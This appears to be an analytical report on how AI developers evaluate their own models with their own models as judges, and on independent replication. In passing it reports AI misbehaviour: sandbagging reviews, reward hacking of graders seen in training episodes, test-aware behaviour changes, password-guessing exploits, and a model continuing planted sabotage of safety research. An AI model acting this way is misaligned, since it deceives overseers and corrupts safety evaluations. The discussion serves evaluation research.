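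The review shows that 19 of the 20 flagged cases were not sandbagging, although several involved other bad behaviour. It doesn't show how many cases, if any, the grader missed, because nobody reviewed the other 980 or so transcripts. The review could therefore only lower the count, by removing false alarms. If Sonnet 4.6 had missed ten cases, it would have caught only one of 11, and the published result would have been the same.

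Anthropic calls this check "lightweight", though its low threshold for review should have reduced the number of misses. But all 20 flagged cases came from AI research tasks. Sonnet 4.6 flagged none of the 597 transcripts from biological risk tests, so for more than half the sample, the conclusion depends entirely on one Claude model's judgment of another.

There is currently no estimate of how many cases the grader missed, but reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would provide one. If a researcher read 100 of the 980 and found no sandbagging, there could still be up to about 27 missed cases, with 95% confidence. Reading 300 and finding none would lower that limit to about eight.

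The constitution test has the same gap. Anthropic describes a close reading of Mythos Preview's lowest-scoring transcripts, which is a sensible way to find what the model does badly. But if the model and its grader misread the constitution in the same way, the transcripts with that error would be among the highest-scoring, and this reading would miss them.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic used Opus 4.7, the preceding model, to help evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 graded the constitution test and summarised training transcripts so that researchers could screen them for worrying behaviour. Anthropic's automated audit of the new model's behaviour used two models as investigators, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also reviewed a near-final draft of the system card.

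A June 2026 critique questioned the construct validity of the Opus 4.8 card, arguing that when all the evaluators come from one model family, their agreement may reflect what the family has in common rather than how well the model behaves. Anthropic had acknowledged that Opus 4.7's biases might affect the scores, but again relied on the label test to argue that the effect was small. The critique objected that this test can't detect shared reasoning or errors.

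Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the point of the task. Signs of such exploitation appeared in the model's internal activity in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and Anthropic considered some of the 0.5% harmless, but they suggest that reading a model's written reasoning misses some of this behaviour.

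The last concern was that Opus 4.8 might behave better because it recognises tests. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and to deceive. However, suppressing a meaningless pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much as suppressing one of those representations, so part of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the model.

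The critique argued that Anthropic stated some of its conclusions about Opus 4.8 more confidently than its methods justified, but didn't claim that the model was unsafe. This seems right, at least about the shared judges. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, the latter by having it run a simulated retail business. Their results are useful because they don't depend on Anthropic's judges in the same way, but their tests covered fewer situations than the audit, which ran roughly 2,600 sessions.

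Anthropic has since changed how it reports models' adherence to the constitution. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out that September. It lists "misaligned with the constitution" as one of several dozen measures in the audit, with no separate constitution test. The audit now has about 4,100 sessions per model.

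In that audit, Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it were the investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. The audit still rated Mythos 5 worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Mythos 5.1, which it rated slightly worse than Opus 5. This ranking is inconsistent with a judge that mainly favoured itself or a company that published only flattering results.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible to complete within the rules. All seven concern situations that the audit might not cover or simulate realistically, rather than problems that the judge might fail to recognise. Anthropic did repeat the label test, and found that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, though the bias was only 0.1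 points out of ten.

The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it again has an automated audit, along with sections on self-serving bias and on testing by UK AISI. Anthropic also had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review the audit transcripts, and a judge score them for evaluation awareness. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

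In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the 43% is hard to use without knowing whether those choices became better or worse, and by how much. This problem is separate from circularity, since a model could also recognise an outsider's test. But outsiders usually can't see inside the model, so Anthropic is in a much better position to measure the effect.

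### Political even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether chatbots treat requests from the political left and right alike. The Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" at the time (Fortune, 2025), so Anthropic had an interest in the result. Unlike the constitution test, this test also compared Claude with other companies' models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out how the company wants Claude to handle politics. Anthropic has trained models towards this since early 2024, by rewarding responses that fit a list of character traits. It also put instructions to the same effect in the system prompt for its own chatbot. The test then measured much the same things:

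| What Anthropic wants from Claude | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Make the best case for most viewpoints when asked | Whether both sides get equally good help |
| Explain different perspectives with nuance | Whether answers acknowledge opposing views |
| Be willing to discuss political issues | How often the model refuses |

The test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains similar requests from opposite sides, such as one for arguments supporting Democratic healthcare policies and one for arguments supporting Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and was also one of the six models tested.

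Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness, the main measure, with 97%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Anthropic treated the top four as roughly equal. The Claude models acknowledged opposing views most often, Opus 4.1 in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, followed by Grok 4 at 34%. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which would have put it behind Grok and Llama, and corrected the figure 11 days later.

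The models also ran under different conditions, with Claude, Grok and Llama using their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini using none. Gemini came first, so a model can do very well without one. But Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, and Claude's included instructions based on the company's own definition of it, much like the chatbot team's. GPT-5 might have closed some of the gap with similar instructions. Testing Claude without its system prompt would show how much of its score came from training.

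### Grading the same answers with GPT-5

To check the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mark some of the answers with the same rubric. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

Much of the 92% agreement could be chance, because most pairs passed. If two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random, they will agree 82% of the time. By that rough standard, agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was just over halfway from chance to perfect. Agreement among the human graders was barely above chance, which may mean that people disagree about what counts as even-handed.

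Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the graders gave each model:

| Measure | Correlation, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Correlation, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On all three measures, the two Claude graders agreed more closely with each other than Sonnet 4.5 did with GPT-5. Similarity between models from the same family would produce this pattern, but so could chance. With only six models, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.98. Llama's very low score could also account for much of the correlation on even-handedness, even if the graders didn't agree about the order of the other five models.

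As graders, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in an appendix, based on 250 prompts, that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by only acknowledging that the issue was complex. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearer or more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Part of the difference may be technical, because the researchers could use Claude's probabilities for each verdict but had only GPT-5's final answers, so they couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both.

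Claude's stricter marking seems closer to the written rubric, which asks for similar depth and strength of evidence. But Claude may also have been better at applying Anthropic's idea of fairness because it learned that idea in training. That would make Claude a more faithful grader without making the idea more widely shared.

Changing the grader did not test the rubric. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate about politics, but none of the three measures checks whether an answer is true. A model could write two equally long, persuasive and misleading essays about immigration, one for each side, and get full marks for even-handedness. Someone who thinks political fairness means following the evidence, even when it favours one side, would want a different test. Anthropic acknowledges that very different measures are possible "and might show quite different results".

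### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI had reported a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less political bias in the company's own tests than any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). GPT-5 came fifth of six models on Anthropic's test.

These results are compatible. GPT-5 could be OpenAI's least biased model so far and still be more biased than Claude or Gemini. The companies may also have meant different things by bias, and each may have worked hardest on the kind it measures. If OpenAI noticed that its models volunteered political opinions and trained them to stop, a test for volunteered opinions would show a real improvement. Anthropic's paired prompts could miss that improvement completely if the earlier models had volunteered opinions equally often to both sides.

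The simplest way to check whether each company's test favors its own model would be to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests on both Claude and GPT-5. If each model did better on its own company's test, at least some of each company's lead would come from its choice of test, as happened when three models wrote their own translation benchmarks. If one model did better on both tests, its lead would be much more convincing, because a competitor designed one of them.

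### Why companies still test their own models

Companies have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. They can test a model before anyone outside has it and before a mistake can do much damage. Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely. Few outside groups could prepare a serious evaluation that quickly, especially for a model they had never seen.

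Companies can also examine how their models are trained. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. An audit then found that about half of the training environments of this kind either encouraged cheating or made it easy, and Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them. An outsider testing the finished model might have seen it guess a password but would have struggled to find out why.

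There is also little sign that these companies design tests they will win. Two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's own on its even-handedness test, and the company published the prompts and grading instructions so that anyone could repeat it. Its card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. These disclosures are good evidence against deliberate rigging but weaker evidence against the problems in the constitution test, since a company can publish everything it finds and still overlook the same flaws as its grader.

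External testers found a result that complicates Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". They gave the model partly finished work in which an AI had begun to sabotage safety research. The later of the two versions they tested continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for the older Opus 4.6. The situation was artificial, because the model had not started the sabotage itself, and Anthropic considers the weakness narrow. Anthropic published the result in its own system card.

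Outside testing may also depend on the company for access and information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR was not paid, but Anthropic provided access to the model and some of the information METR used. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation covered the model's ability to do AI research, so it doesn't independently check Anthropic's scores for honesty, political fairness or adherence to the constitution.

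## What happens when someone else repeats the grading

Anthropic had GPT-5 re-grade answers from its political test. The comparison showed how often the two graders disagreed, but not which one was closer to what people would say. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) ran this kind of check on answers people had already voted on. A second judge from another company helped expose a bad judge but added nothing when the first judge was already good.

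### Five judges and 4,000 votes

The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. Han and Kim took 4,000 votes from 2025 in which the visitor had picked a winner. These votes covered nine models in 33 different pairings.

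Three models from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google then judged the same contests. Each judge saw every pair of answers once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie unless the judge picked the same system both times. The judging cost about $157.

Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. One hypothesis was that judges often disagree with people about individual answers but still put systems in roughly the right order, which is a common and reassuring idea in this field. To support it, the median rank correlation with the human ranking had to be above 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, but it was 0.67.

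| Judge | Agreement on individual contests (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Rank correlation with voters | Pairs of systems in the opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

A random ranking would reverse about 18 of the 36 pairs, so Luna's was only slightly better than random. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain the poor ranking. Without Luna, the median correlation would have been 0.78, still just short of the threshold. These correlations are also imprecise, because with only nine systems, a few swaps between closely matched ones can change them a lot.

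The two large Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheap Haiku and Flash-Lite did. The larger models may be worse judges, or they may give more weight to whether an answer is correct and less to how it looks, which is one explanation Han and Kim offer. Votes alone can't settle this, because they record what visitors liked.

Much of the disagreement concerned particular companies' systems. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. Compared with voters, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own company. But Haiku marked Anthropic's systems down, and Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured them more than any Claude judge did.

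Flash-Lite's preference for Google's systems came to 0.19 on a scale where a win counts as 1. The same calculation gives 0.15 for Haiku, which has no tie to Google. Google's systems were also popular with voters, and a judge that consistently follows the majority view will favour a popular system more heavily than individual voters do, because their votes are split. Most of Flash-Lite's apparent bias therefore probably doesn't come from its tie to Google.

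### What a second company's judge added

Suppose a team has no human votes, only one judge's conclusion that system A beats system B. The team might ask another company's model to judge the same answers and trust the conclusion only if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this approach with the cheap judge from each company, on the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a statistically clear favourite.

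| Source of the conclusion | Clear conclusions (of 23) | Conclusions that matched voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's clear conclusions matched the voters' (the study calls this precision), compared with 90% when two judges had to agree. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 5 to 19 percentage points, so the registered hypothesis held. But all of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached 96% alone, which is higher than the 90% average for pairs, and requiring the two of them to agree did not improve precision.

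The filter also discarded correct conclusions. Any combination that included Luna reached a conclusion on only 35% of the pairs. Adding Luna to Haiku would have lost 15 correct conclusions and kept Haiku's only wrong one, because all three judges made that mistake. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge.

Han and Kim point out that a team can't tell from the agreement itself whether its second judge behaves like Luna or like Flash-Lite. That is true of any one comparison, but a team making 23 would notice that its second judge had confirmed only eight. It would still need some human verdicts to find out which judge was wrong.

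The study's registered plan had six judges, including an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from a fourth provider. Han and Kim dropped that model after seeing results from the three Claude judges, because they had not opened an account to run it. They had not yet analysed the remaining five judges together, so it is hard to see how they could have picked the change to help their hypothesis. But the improvement depends entirely on one bad judge out of three, and a fourth cheap judge could have made it noticeably larger or smaller.

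### When every judge disagrees with the voter

In 15.8% of the contests where all three cheap judges picked a winner, they all picked the answer the voter had rejected. If each judge's disagreements with voters had been independent of the others', this would have happened 3.5% of the time, the product of their three separate disagreement rates.

A bias shared by the judges could explain the 15.8%. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree because of a shared bias or a memorised shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. But the 15.8% doesn't prove a shared bias, because voters' mistakes could also produce it. Suppose three judges always pick the better answer, and voters carelessly pick the worse one 15% of the time. All three judges would then disagree with the voter in 15% of contests, far more than the 0.3% or so expected if their disagreements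 were independent, even though none of them is biased.

Two of Han and Kim's results suggest that odd votes explain much of the judges' shared disagreement with voters. The judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs of systems, and odd votes should mostly average out at that level. Their shared disagreements were also less common when voters clearly preferred one system to the other. Neither analysis was in the registered plan. Each contest had only one vote, and it would take several people voting on each to distinguish a biased panel from a careless voter.

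Arena (2026) also compared LLM judges with its own voters, and reported in September that the judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This figure is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the same model judging with that excess would choose them 68% of the time.

According to Han and Kim's summary, Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English contests from 2026. Most of the models favoured their own answers and those of sibling models, and they agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

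Careless voting alone probably doesn't explain that figure. If 60.6% of visitors would side with the judges in each of these contests, any two visitors would agree only about 52% of the time, barely more often than by chance. That seems too low for contests in which twelve models all picked the same winner, so models and visitors probably favor different things.

Arena has an interest in this question. Its *AutoEval Scores* reports that an automatic scorer, which the company trained on millions of its own votes, predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges. The scorer has an obvious advantage if the test also uses Arena's votes. But Han and Kim, who have no apparent stake in the scorer, also found low agreement between judges and voters.

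### What one vote can stand for

An Arena vote shows which of two answers one visitor preferred on one occasion. This is useful because the visitor wrote the prompt, knows what they wanted, and can't be swayed by the models' names. But one vote is weak evidence of what most people would prefer, and even thousands of votes reflect only the preferences of people who visit Arena.

Votes also don't show which answer is correct. A visitor who asks how long opened pesto keeps might vote for the longer, more careful answer without knowing whether five days is right. If the chatbot team's new system prompt won more votes, the team would learn that visitors liked the hedged answers, which its own rubric can't show, but not whether the stated confidence was accurate. Arena seems to recognise the general problem, since in July 2026 it introduced a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well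 as preference.

Researchers also tend to discard the votes that are hardest to interpret. Han and Kim left out ties and votes that both answers were bad, which removed 27% of the votes remaining at that stage. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar website run by the French government, also drops ties. Excluding these votes makes it easier to compare a judge with voters, but the results then don't show whether a judge can recognize when two answers are equally good or equally useless.

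Keeping the ties raises a different problem. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a tie as a draw between two players, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question that reading in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. A visitor might vote for a tie because the models are equally capable, or because the question was so easy that almost any model would have answered it well.

Finally, votes go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters' standards have risen over time. Most of Han and Kim's judges were released in 2026 and the votes are from 2025, so some of the gap between the judges and the votes might reflect a change in what people expect.

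### The same judge after an update

A team that keeps using one company's models can still end up with a different judge, because companies regularly replace their models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals with the same instructions.

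| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Change beyond rerunning one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The 59% needs to be compared with the last column, because the scores are noisy and scoring proposals twice with the same version also changes which ones reach the top 30%. Most of the turnover for Mistral would probably have appeared without an update, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the new version.

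Zhang and Yang divide these changes into three kinds. If a judge becomes more lenient towards everything, as Qwen mostly did, a team can roughly correct the average. A judge can also change differently for weak and strong proposals. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so any single correction would be wrong for one group or the other. If the judge changes the order of the proposals, no adjustment to the old scores will recover the new ones, and the team has to score everything again.

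The new Gemma may well be the better judge. On a set of test proposals, the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals was almost four times as wide as the old version's. But the two versions score on different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Mistral had the third kind of problem, a loss of resolution. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It seems to have failed at converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version did not have this problem when it scored code reviews.

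Commercial models also changed between versions. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the main set of proposals. The four updates show that newer judges aren't always stricter, but four are too few to establish how judges usually change.

A change like this could easily mislead the chatbot team. Suppose it scored the old answers in March and the new ones in September, and the judge became 0.33 standard deviations more lenient in between. At the earlier example's standard deviation of 2 points, that would add about 0.7 points to the measured gain, more than the real improvement of 0.5. The team can avoid this by scoring both sets of stored answers with the same version of the judge, if the company still offers it. Han and Kim published every verdict partly because the companies may retire the judges they used.

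### How many human labels a judge can save

One compromise is to have a model grade everything and people grade a random sample. The sample shows how far the model's grades are off on average, and the team corrects for that. This needs fewer human labels than grading everything by hand. But as Han and Kim explain, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if the grading model is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

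A standard result in statistics helps to explain the limit. If verdicts from the judge are so cheap that the team can collect as many as it likes:

human labels needed with the judge = (1 − r²) × human labels needed without it

Suppose a system answers 90 of every 100 questions correctly, and 90% of the judge's verdicts are also correct. The most useful judge with that accuracy would catch all ten wrong answers but also reject ten right ones. Only half of the answers it rejected would be wrong, which makes r² about 0.44, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A team that needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would need about 560 with it. As the system and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the largest possible reduction in human labels approaches one half.

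The theorem matters most for the newest models, because often no better model exists to judge them. For example, Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to help evaluate Opus 4.8. The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates, which may be true if the judge has an official answer to compare with.

Han and Kim's results depended on which model was the judge. With Haiku or Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas it took 50 or more human votes in eight of those pairs. Even with 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to settle on the voters' favourite in six pairs, Opus in eight and Luna in 16. Nobody could have known in advance that Haiku and Flash-Lite were the judges to use. More verdicts from a biased judge only make the wrong answer more precise, so a small set of human labels is probably better spent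 on choosing the judge.

### When outsiders run the test again

Re-grading uses the same outputs. When outsiders rerun the whole test, the score can also change because the model has a different setup, version or computing budget. A good example is OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had verified that score for GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

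Grading probably doesn't explain the gap, because software scores the model's actions and no judge decides which answer sounds better. The setups differ in what the model can remember. As ARC Prize explains, the standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The adapted setup uses features designed by the model's developer, which can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

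A larger budget doesn't explain the gap either, at least for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for $26,000 on the standard setup and 99.9% for $19,000 on the adapted one. The adapted run may have cost less because the model could reuse its earlier work. Changing the setup added 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while moving from the older model to the newer one on the standard setup added only 7.6.

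The setup may also affect which company ranks first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. But ARC Prize's table lists Claude at 97.72%, below OpenAI's 100%. The higher Claude figure presumably comes from a setup adapted to Claude.

OpenAI had objected to the standard setup before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official version, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with its own settings and claimed a better result than Claude Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

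People who use a model through OpenAI's own software benefit from its memory features, so the adapted score may better reflect what they are buying. The standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now treats these as separate questions and reports the results separately.

The Next Web's headline about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, slightly overstates the harness's role. The harness, which is the software around the model, preserved the model's own reasoning but didn't supply the solutions. OpenAI influenced how its model ran, but ARC Prize kept control of the test and the scoring, which is much less circular than a developer grading its own model against a rubric it wrote.

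An earlier dispute, over a mathematics test called FrontierMath, was harder to explain because several things changed at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation that had created the test with OpenAI's funding, tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Both scores are now far out of date, but they show that a second score alone does little to explain why results differ.

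FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, so a lenient grader was again an unlikely cause. The model had changed, because OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a better internal setup. OpenAI's result probably came from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

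OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which led some people to suspect that its first score was inflated. Epoch AI's lower score doesn't confirm that suspicion, because the other differences could explain the whole gap. To measure the effect of each difference, Epoch AI would have needed to run the December model on its own setup and then change one thing at a time, but OpenAI never released that model.

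## What independent evaluation and replication require

A check like Epoch AI's is more useful when people know which parts of the original evaluation it replaces. Outsiders can replace the grader, the rubric, the outputs or the entire study, and each replacement removes some errors and leaves others.

### Degrees of independence

The table lists five checks on the chatbot team's result, from weakest to strongest. Each check includes the changes in the rows above it.

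| Check | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model grades the same answers | Leniency peculiar to the first grader | Mistakes that both models make, and everything wrong with the rubric |
| People grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them | Favouritism based on labels, and mistakes common to language models | The rubric, and people's own weakness for careful-sounding prose |
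| Outsiders write the rubric | Marks for features the team had in mind when it wrote the system prompt | Unrepresentative questions and answers |
| Outsiders collect new answers from the released chatbot | Lucky or hand-picked answers, and differences between the tested and released versions | The team's influence over what to test and what to publish |
| People with no stake repeat the whole study | The team's influence over the study and its publication | Assumptions that most researchers in the field share |

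A team that can make only one change should usually replace the rubric. In the invented figures given earlier, a new rubric removed 2.5 points of false gain, while a new grader removed only 0.5. Changing the grader is more tempting because running a second model takes an afternoon, while finding outsiders to write criteria may take weeks.

Blinding human graders is hard because they can recognize the new chatbot by its hedges. The team could ask its graders afterwards to guess which version wrote each answer. If they guess right 90% of the time, the blinding has failed, even if the grading screen didn't show which version was which.

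An outside rubric needs more than one author. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected financial models that different professional analysts had built for the same company, and graded each model as if another analyst's figures were correct. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. Analysts agreed fairly often on figures they could look up, such as the risk-free interest rate (66% of pairs), but rarely on the discount rate for future cash flows (13%), which takes judgement. If the chatbot team hired one outside expert on uncertainty, it might only replace its own idea of good hedging with that expert's.

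In GAUGE, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, AI agents build a complete financial model from three years of a company's accounts. The benchmark uses exact checks where there is one right answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For some matters of judgement, it accepts a range of values that professionals use. The chatbot team could similarly use an official answer for how long pesto keeps and a range of acceptable hedging based on several outsiders' opinions.

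Collecting new answers matters because the stored ones may be the best of several batches, or may come from a version the team never released. Outsiders who put new questions to the released chatbot avoid both problems, but they have to choose its settings, and some ARC-AGI-3 scores changed by 30 points or more depending on the setup.

Even a full replication does not test the assumptions that the whole field shares. Gasser (2026) argues in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the measurements used to verify AI models come from the same ecosystem as the models, and that the same competitive pressures shape both. This is a good reason for people outside AI research to run replications, since they might ask why nobody has checked what users do with the models' answers.

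### Designing the evaluation

A team can't adjust a rubric to favour its system if the rubric is final before the system exists, but it needs a record to prove the timing. GAUGE keeps a record for its data, noting the spreadsheet, row and label behind every number it gives to the agents. A record for a rubric would list who wrote each criterion, when, and what they had seen of the system by then. Lu and colleagues also sorted their 56 criteria into mechanical work and financial judgement before scoring anything. They later found that all 24 agents did better on the mechanical criteria, a result they couldn't have produced by re-sorting the criteria afterwards.

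GAUGE's developers have some stake in its results. Six of the 16 authors, including the project leader, work for StepFun, whose agent came 17th out of 24. Other companies built the other 23 agents, which probably protects the comparison better than any record could.

Fixing the rubric early can even make things worse if the developers then build their system to fit it, as the AI audiologist's developers did. So developers should not see the test items, or at least not all of them. GAUGE holds back roughly 600 of its 1,001 professional workbooks for future tasks and keeps analysts' forecasts out of the material the agents receive.

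A model can learn what a test rewards from similar examples, so keeping the test items out of its training data does not fully prevent this. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on tasks from 200 companies that did not appear in the test. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points out of 100, but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9 and its overall score barely changed. The gains were mostly in the quantities that GAUGE compares with professional ranges. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model had learned where professional numbers usually fall, but not the judgement behind them.

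Withholding items also makes a test harder for outsiders to criticise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators document their metrics, data and procedures, but allows them to withhold details that would undermine the evaluation if they became public. One compromise would be to publish the rubric's definition and a few sample items, and have a third party keep the rest.

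Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results. Han and Kim's plan let readers see that they had dropped a judge. The chatbot team's plan would name the criteria, the judge and its version, the number of questions, and the outside measures that the team would accept as a fair test. This would stop the team from trying five rubrics and reporting only the best, though it wouldn't improve a bad rubric.

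Released prompts and outputs let other people re-grade the work. Lu and colleagues say they are releasing materials that include every criterion, the judge's prompts and all five of its votes on each criterion it marked. They can share the workbooks only under a research agreement, because a commercial provider licenses them, and the paper did not yet have links to the data when it appeared. Without outputs, outsiders can spot an overlap between rubric and system, as with the AI audiologist, but can't measure its effect.

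A team also needs to check its grader's accuracy against experts, as RAND did with GPT-4.1. GAUGE's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the consensus of three experts on 86.7% of 460 cases, while the experts agreed with one another on 89.4%. The gap is probably larger than those figures suggest, since agreeing with a consensus is usually easier than agreeing with one person. The judge's agreement with experts was lowest on valuation (82.9%), where good judgement matters most for GAUGE.

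The two top-scoring agents on GAUGE were Claude models, so Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol re-grade 96 of the results. It agreed with the original marks on 73.5% of criteria and was about five points stricter overall, but showed no sign of treating one company's agents differently. It also ranked Claude Fable 5 first, above itself. This is reassuring about favouritism, but the re-grading used the same rubric.

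Finally, a team should measure the same construct with a separate method. Lu and colleagues partly did this by giving their tasks to 55 people. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, compared with 53.4 for the best agent. A test of financial skill should rank the three groups in that order, and the results could have contradicted it. But everyone was scored with the same rubric, so seniors might have gained some marks just by knowing the profession's conventions. Comparing the forecasts with the companies' later results would be a more independent measure. Similarly, the chatbot team could check the chatbot's stated confidence against the facts and count readers' mistakes.

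### What the checks cost

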